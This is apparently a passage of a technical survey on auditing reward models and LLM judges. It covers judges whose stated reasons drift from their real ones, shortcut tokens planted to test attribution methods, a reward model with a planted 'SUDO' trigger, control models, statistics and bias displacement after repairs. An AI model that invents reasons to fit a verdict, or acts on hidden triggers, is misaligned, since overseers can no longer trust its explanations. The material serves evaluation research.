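| Training | Correct verdicts | Decisive differences found | Correct verdict without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict and differences | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

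Training the judge on verdicts alone kept its accuracy about the same, but its reasons moved away from the decisive differences. Chen and colleagues think the judge had learned to guess from surface cues and invent criteria to fit. A simpler explanation for part of the change may be that the judge listed fewer differences. In a related test, the judge trained on verdicts listed an average of 2.5 per pair, down from 3.2, and a shorter list will usually contain fewer of the decisive ones. But its accuracy on RM-Bench, which includes subtle errors and varied styles, also fell from 73.5 to 71.8 percent, as one would expect if it had begun to rely on shortcuts.

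The full version's figures need some caution because its training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures. Language models produced the reference lists for both training and testing, so a high match may partly mean that RightDiff describes differences the way those models do. Listing the right differences also doesn't prove that they determined the verdict, since a judge could choose the longer response because of its length and then describe its merits accurately.

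To find out whether a judge's stated reasons are its real ones, a tester has to change something that could affect the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changes the metadata labels attached to summaries. Judges often adjusted their explanations to fit the label. The study covers only summarisation and gives no confidence intervals.

A similar test could change the context. RightDiff should treat length as material only if the prompt specifies a length, so a tester could take two correct answers, one short and one long, and compare the judge's reasons and verdict before and after adding "Answer in one sentence" to the prompt. If the judge starts listing length as material but still picks the long answer, the instruction affected its reasons, but those reasons aren't determining its verdict.

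## Checking the tests on reward models whose behaviour is known

When a test finds that a reward model hardly uses its prompt, either the model or the test could be at fault. A tester can find out which by running the same test on a model whose use of the prompt is already known. Nobody knows this for a released model, so the tester has to build a model for the purpose.

### Planting a shortcut

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers on data in which they had planted a shortcut, to test which attribution methods could find the words a classifier relies on.

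One study added altered copies of some examples to datasets such as film reviews, making each dataset 20 percent larger. In the simplest version, each copy contained a made-up token, "#0" or "#1", which determined its label. In a harder version, that token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In a third, each copy contained both "#0" and "#1", and their order determined the label.

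Two checks confirmed that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. On test sets where every example contained the shortcut, classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7 percent of the time. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50 percent on the same examples, so nothing else in the text predicted the label.

The attribution methods then had to rank the planted tokens first. The table shows the lowest and highest share of planted tokens that each method found, across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

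| Attribution method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered inputs | 0.66–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

A method that worked for one network could fail for the other, and success on an easy shortcut didn't carry over to a harder one. For the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts, but only 35 percent of the shortcut tokens when the shortcut needed two tokens and the reviews were long. All these results come from one training run per classifier.

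For a reward model, the shortcut should depend on both the prompt and the response. A tester could add "#0" to a prompt and "#1" to one of the two responses, and label that response the winner. Other examples would contain "#0" alone or "#1" alone, with their labels unchanged. Erasing "#0" from the prompt should then remove the advantage that "#1" gives, while erasing some other token should not.

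The reward model with the "SUDO" trigger, described in the previous section, has a planted shortcut in its prompt and could serve the same purpose. But a rare token with a fixed meaning is easy to detect, so a test that finds one may still miss subtler uses of the prompt.

### Three control models

To check a test of whether a model uses its prompt at all, a tester can train three reward models from the same language model.

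The first reward model is trained on preference pairs with the prompts removed. It was built from a language model that processes its whole input, so a prompt could still change its scores. The scoring code should therefore remove prompts during testing too. Every measure of prompt use must then be exactly zero, and any other result means the code has a bug.

For the second model, the tester shuffles the prompts in the training data, so that each pair of responses keeps its label but gets another pair's prompt. The prompt then contains no useful information about the label. Erasing it may still change the margin because the input becomes unusual, and that change gives a rough idea of how much unusual input could affect a real model's result. The tester should measure the change on new pairs, since a large network can memorise which prompt accompanied which responses in training.

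The third model learns from pairs in which only the prompt decides the label. Each pair of responses appears twice, with two different prompts and opposite labels. A model that ignores the prompt has the same margin m both times, so its total loss on the two examples is:

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

This loss is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 1.39. Training therefore discourages any preference based on the responses alone, and the model can reduce the loss below 1.39 only by using the prompt.

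The RPR dataset of Pitis and colleagues contains reversals of this kind. An easier way to get them is to take any two prompts with a response to each, and treat each response as the better one under its own prompt. RRM's training data follows a similar rule, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that RRM's theoretical guarantee assumes that a response written for another prompt is worse. A control trained this way may learn only to match topics, so it can't show whether a test detects finer uses of the prompt.

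A sound test should give roughly these results on new pairs:

| Measure | Prompts removed | Prompts shuffled | Only the prompt decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change in margin when the prompt is erased | 0 | Small, from the unusual input | Large |
| Average two-by-two contrast | 0 | About 0 | Clearly positive |
| Accuracy on reversals | 50% | About 50% | Well above 50% |
| Accuracy on pairs decided by general quality | High | High | Possibly near 50% |

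The last row helps check that a test measures prompt use rather than overall quality. The third model could do poorly on ordinary comparisons but should still get the strongest results in the other rows.

The zero-score rule for missing prompts, described earlier, shows why testers need more than one kind of test. If a tester adds the rule to the first model, the model can wrongly pass the deletion test, but its accuracy on reversals stays at 50 percent.

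A tester can also use control models to measure how sensitive a test is, by adding λ times the third model's score to the first model's score and varying λ. Suppose the first model scores one response 1 point above the other under both prompts, while the third scores it 2 points higher under one prompt and 2 points lower under the other. The combined margins are 1 + 2λ and 1 − 2λ. The contrast between these margins is 4λ, which is above zero for any positive λ, but the ranking reverses only when λ exceeds 0.5, so a test that counts reversals would miss the prompt's effect on this pair at smaller values of λ.

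### Controls within one test

Some checks need no extra model. Suppose the prompt is "My sister is visiting tomorrow. How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" and erasing "soft yolk" lowers the margin by 0.6. Part of that fall could come from damaging the sentence. To check this, the tester can erase 19 random spans of the same token length from the rest of the prompt. If "soft yolk" were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest fall.

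This control doesn't work when the test erases the whole prompt, because no other span is left in it. An equal-length prompt from another example is the closest substitute.

The rewording baseline for reversals is accurate only if the paraphrases preserve the task. If 10 percent of them changed the task, roughly the share in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment, and half of those reversed a ranking, they would add 5 percentage points to the baseline, so a sample of the paraphrases is worth reading.

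The tester needs a separate baseline for numerical noise. To get one, they can score identical inputs twice, changing the batch size or type of graphics processor the second time, and record how much each margin changes. A reversal counts only if its change in margin is larger than, say, 99 percent of these baseline changes.

### Statistics for groups of responses

Four responses to one prompt form six pairs, so 100 prompts give 600 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because each response appears in three of them and a confusing prompt can affect all six of its pairs.

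A simple solution is to resample whole prompts. The tester draws 100 prompts at random, allowing repeats, keeps all six pairs from each, and recalculates the average result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the averages gives a confidence interval.

If each prompt has k pairs and results for the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent pairs. For six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 2.5. The 600 pairs then give about as much precision as 240 independent ones, and the correct interval is about 1.6 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

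Testing two models on the same pairs gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because a pair that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. If their results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is a fifth of what it would be with separate samples, so the test needs only a fifth as many pairs per model for the same precision.

The number of pairs also determines which reversal rates a test can detect. If a change to the prompt reverses 5 percent of a model's rankings, a test of 59 independent pairs still has about a 5 percent chance of finding no reversals.

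It takes more pairs to show that changing the question causes more reversals than rewording it. Suppose the tester makes both edits to every prompt. Let b be the share of pairs that only the changed question reverses and c the share that only the rewording reverses. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the approximate number of pairs is:

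n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

| Only the changed question reverses | Only the rewording reverses | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 72 |
| 11% | 4% | 238 |
| 6% | 4% | 1,960 |

These figures assume one pair per prompt. With two pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number of pairs needed rises from 238 to 310, drawn from 155 prompts.

Finally, testers often run many tests at once. Twenty-six models with ten edits each give 260 tests, and about 13 would look significant at the 5 percent level even if no edit had any effect. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/L, and accepts the first k results. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits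 are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so it accepts three results, whereas an uncorrected 5 percent threshold would accept four.

### Reward Auditor

Zang and colleagues combine several of these ideas in Reward Auditor, which tests whether harmless edits make a reward model less confident in the right response. For each pair, it measures how much an edit changes the Bradley-Terry probability of the chosen response.

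If the edit has no systematic effect, a fall should be as likely as an equal rise. Reward Auditor therefore flips the sign of each difference at random, recalculates the test statistic, and repeats this B times. If c of the recalculated statistics are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

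Five of the ten edits alter the prompt, for example by adding typos or a meaningless web link. The other five alter the responses by replacing words with synonyms, translating the text, lengthening it, adding Markdown, or combining translation with a more detailed structure. To correct for multiple tests, the framework includes a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that sets looser limits for groups of edits likely to contain more real effects.

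On RM-Bench's chat questions, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models tested, and synonyms did so for 20. A random web link after the prompt affected 13. Zang and colleagues write that 21 models failed on both prompt and response edits, but their results table shows only 15 with significant falls in confidence for both kinds of edit.

A reward model that ignores the prompt would pass all five prompt-edit tests perfectly, because no change to the prompt can affect its margin. Passing is therefore evidence of faithfulness only for a model that also responds when the prompt's meaning changes.

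The test also flags only falls in confidence. Adding Markdown to the responses raised the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by 0.49 standard deviations, the largest rise in the table, but the test doesn't count this as a problem.

Flipping signs is valid only if the differences are symmetrical around zero when the edit has no effect. Zang and colleagues show that the differences often don't follow a normal distribution, which is a good reason to avoid an ordinary t-test, but some of these distributions may also be asymmetrical. The procedure also flips each pair separately, but if a dataset has several pairs per prompt, the tester should flip all of a prompt's pairs together.

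To see whether the results matter for training, the researchers chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. They used each to train one language model on ordinary prompts and another on prompts and responses with similar edits. GPT-5 then compared each pair of language models on 100 prompts. The language model trained with edits tended to do worse when the reward model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

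That correlation is strong partly because the ten models came from two selected groups, one high-risk and one low-risk. If every high-risk model did worse than every low-risk one but the order within each group were random, the expected correlation would still be −0.76. The experiment is decent evidence that the two groups differ, but much weaker evidence that the risk score can rank models within a group.

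### The same model on different audit data

The conclusion about a model can change with the dataset. Zang and colleagues repeated their audit on RewardBench's chat questions and found that, for almost every edit, more models had significant drops than on RM-Bench.

An informal audit of ArmoRM, posted on a forum without peer review, found a larger difference. It tested how well each of the model's 19 labelled scores, such as helpfulness and verbosity, predicted by itself which response people had chosen. It reported that only one score was valid on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2.

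These counts exaggerate the contrast. The audit describes the failed scores on HH-RLHF as no better than chance, but its cut-off for a valid score was 65 percent accuracy. Two of the failed scores had accuracies of about 60 and 61 percent, which is well above chance for 800 pairs. The HelpSteer2 count can't have used the same cut-off, because at least four of the scores counted as valid had accuracies between 58 and 64 percent.

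The result for verbosity is more convincing. The verbosity score picked the human choice in 39 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs. The audit then selected HelpSteer2 pairs that differed by at least two points in human ratings of verbosity but by no more than one point in any other rating. The score picked the more verbose response in 95 percent of these pairs. It seems to measure verbosity well, and people have no reason to always choose the wordier response.

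The helpfulness score's 43 percent on HH-RLHF may have a similar explanation. Some of that dataset's labels mark the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and the audit used the first 800 pairs instead of a random sample. If many of those pairs were labelled for harmlessness, people may often have rejected the more helpful response. An audit of a score for a particular quality needs pairs whose labels depend on that quality, just as an audit of prompt use needs pairs whose labels depend on the prompt.

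### A cured bias or a displaced one

Even a well-chosen dataset may not show whether a repair worked. Suppose a developer changes a reward model to stop it favouring long responses, and its scores on a fixed test set no longer depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test set can't always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes something useful.

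The reason is that the repair's effect depends on the language model that the developer goes on to train. A simple case shows how. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as length and expressed confidence, and these features follow a normal distribution in the language model's original responses. Training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. Removing a weight of g on length then changes the average of another feature j by:

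−g × cov(length, j) / β

With g = 0.5 and β = 1, confidence rises by 0.2 if its covariance with length is −0.4, falls by 0.2 if the covariance is 0.4, and stays the same if it is zero. This covariance is a property of the original language model, so a test set of other models' responses may not reveal it.

The proof uses this type of setting, keeping the reward model, the repair and the test set fixed and varying only the original language model. With one model, the repair succeeds. With a second, it succeeds but also shifts an irrelevant feature. With a third, it shifts such a feature without improving the true quality of the responses, and with a fourth, it only makes quality worse. Every measurement on the test set is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

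The theorem shows that these cases exist but not how common they are. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the tester has a fixed list of non-redundant features. Each feature must be able to vary while the others stay the same, which Lamparth and colleagues admit is fragile for real text. For instance, the number of exclamation marks can't exceed the length of the response. The argument also doesn't apply in the same way if the test set comes from the language model that the developer will train.

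According to a second theorem, measuring the responses after training is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is close to true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by how true quality and the irrelevant features change after training. In practice, nobody can measure true quality directly, and a tester can check only the features on the list.

The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty for length. Under the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The rise in confidence is small and may be because shorter answers leave out hedges. But the loss of accuracy is serious,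 and measuring only response length would not have revealed it.

Another of their results shows why it matters to compare responses to the same prompt. They applied a published correction for length bias to five reward models. Across all responses to a set of general requests, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, mostly because the correction removed differences between prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one.

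Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out displacement. They recommend testing a repaired reward model with at least two different language models, either by training them with it or by using it to pick the best of several responses. A developer who has retrained a reward model to use its prompt could do the same, then run the reversal test on the selected responses. If accuracy is high on the original pairs but close to 50 percent on the selected responses, the reward model has probably found a new way to score responses without using the prompt.
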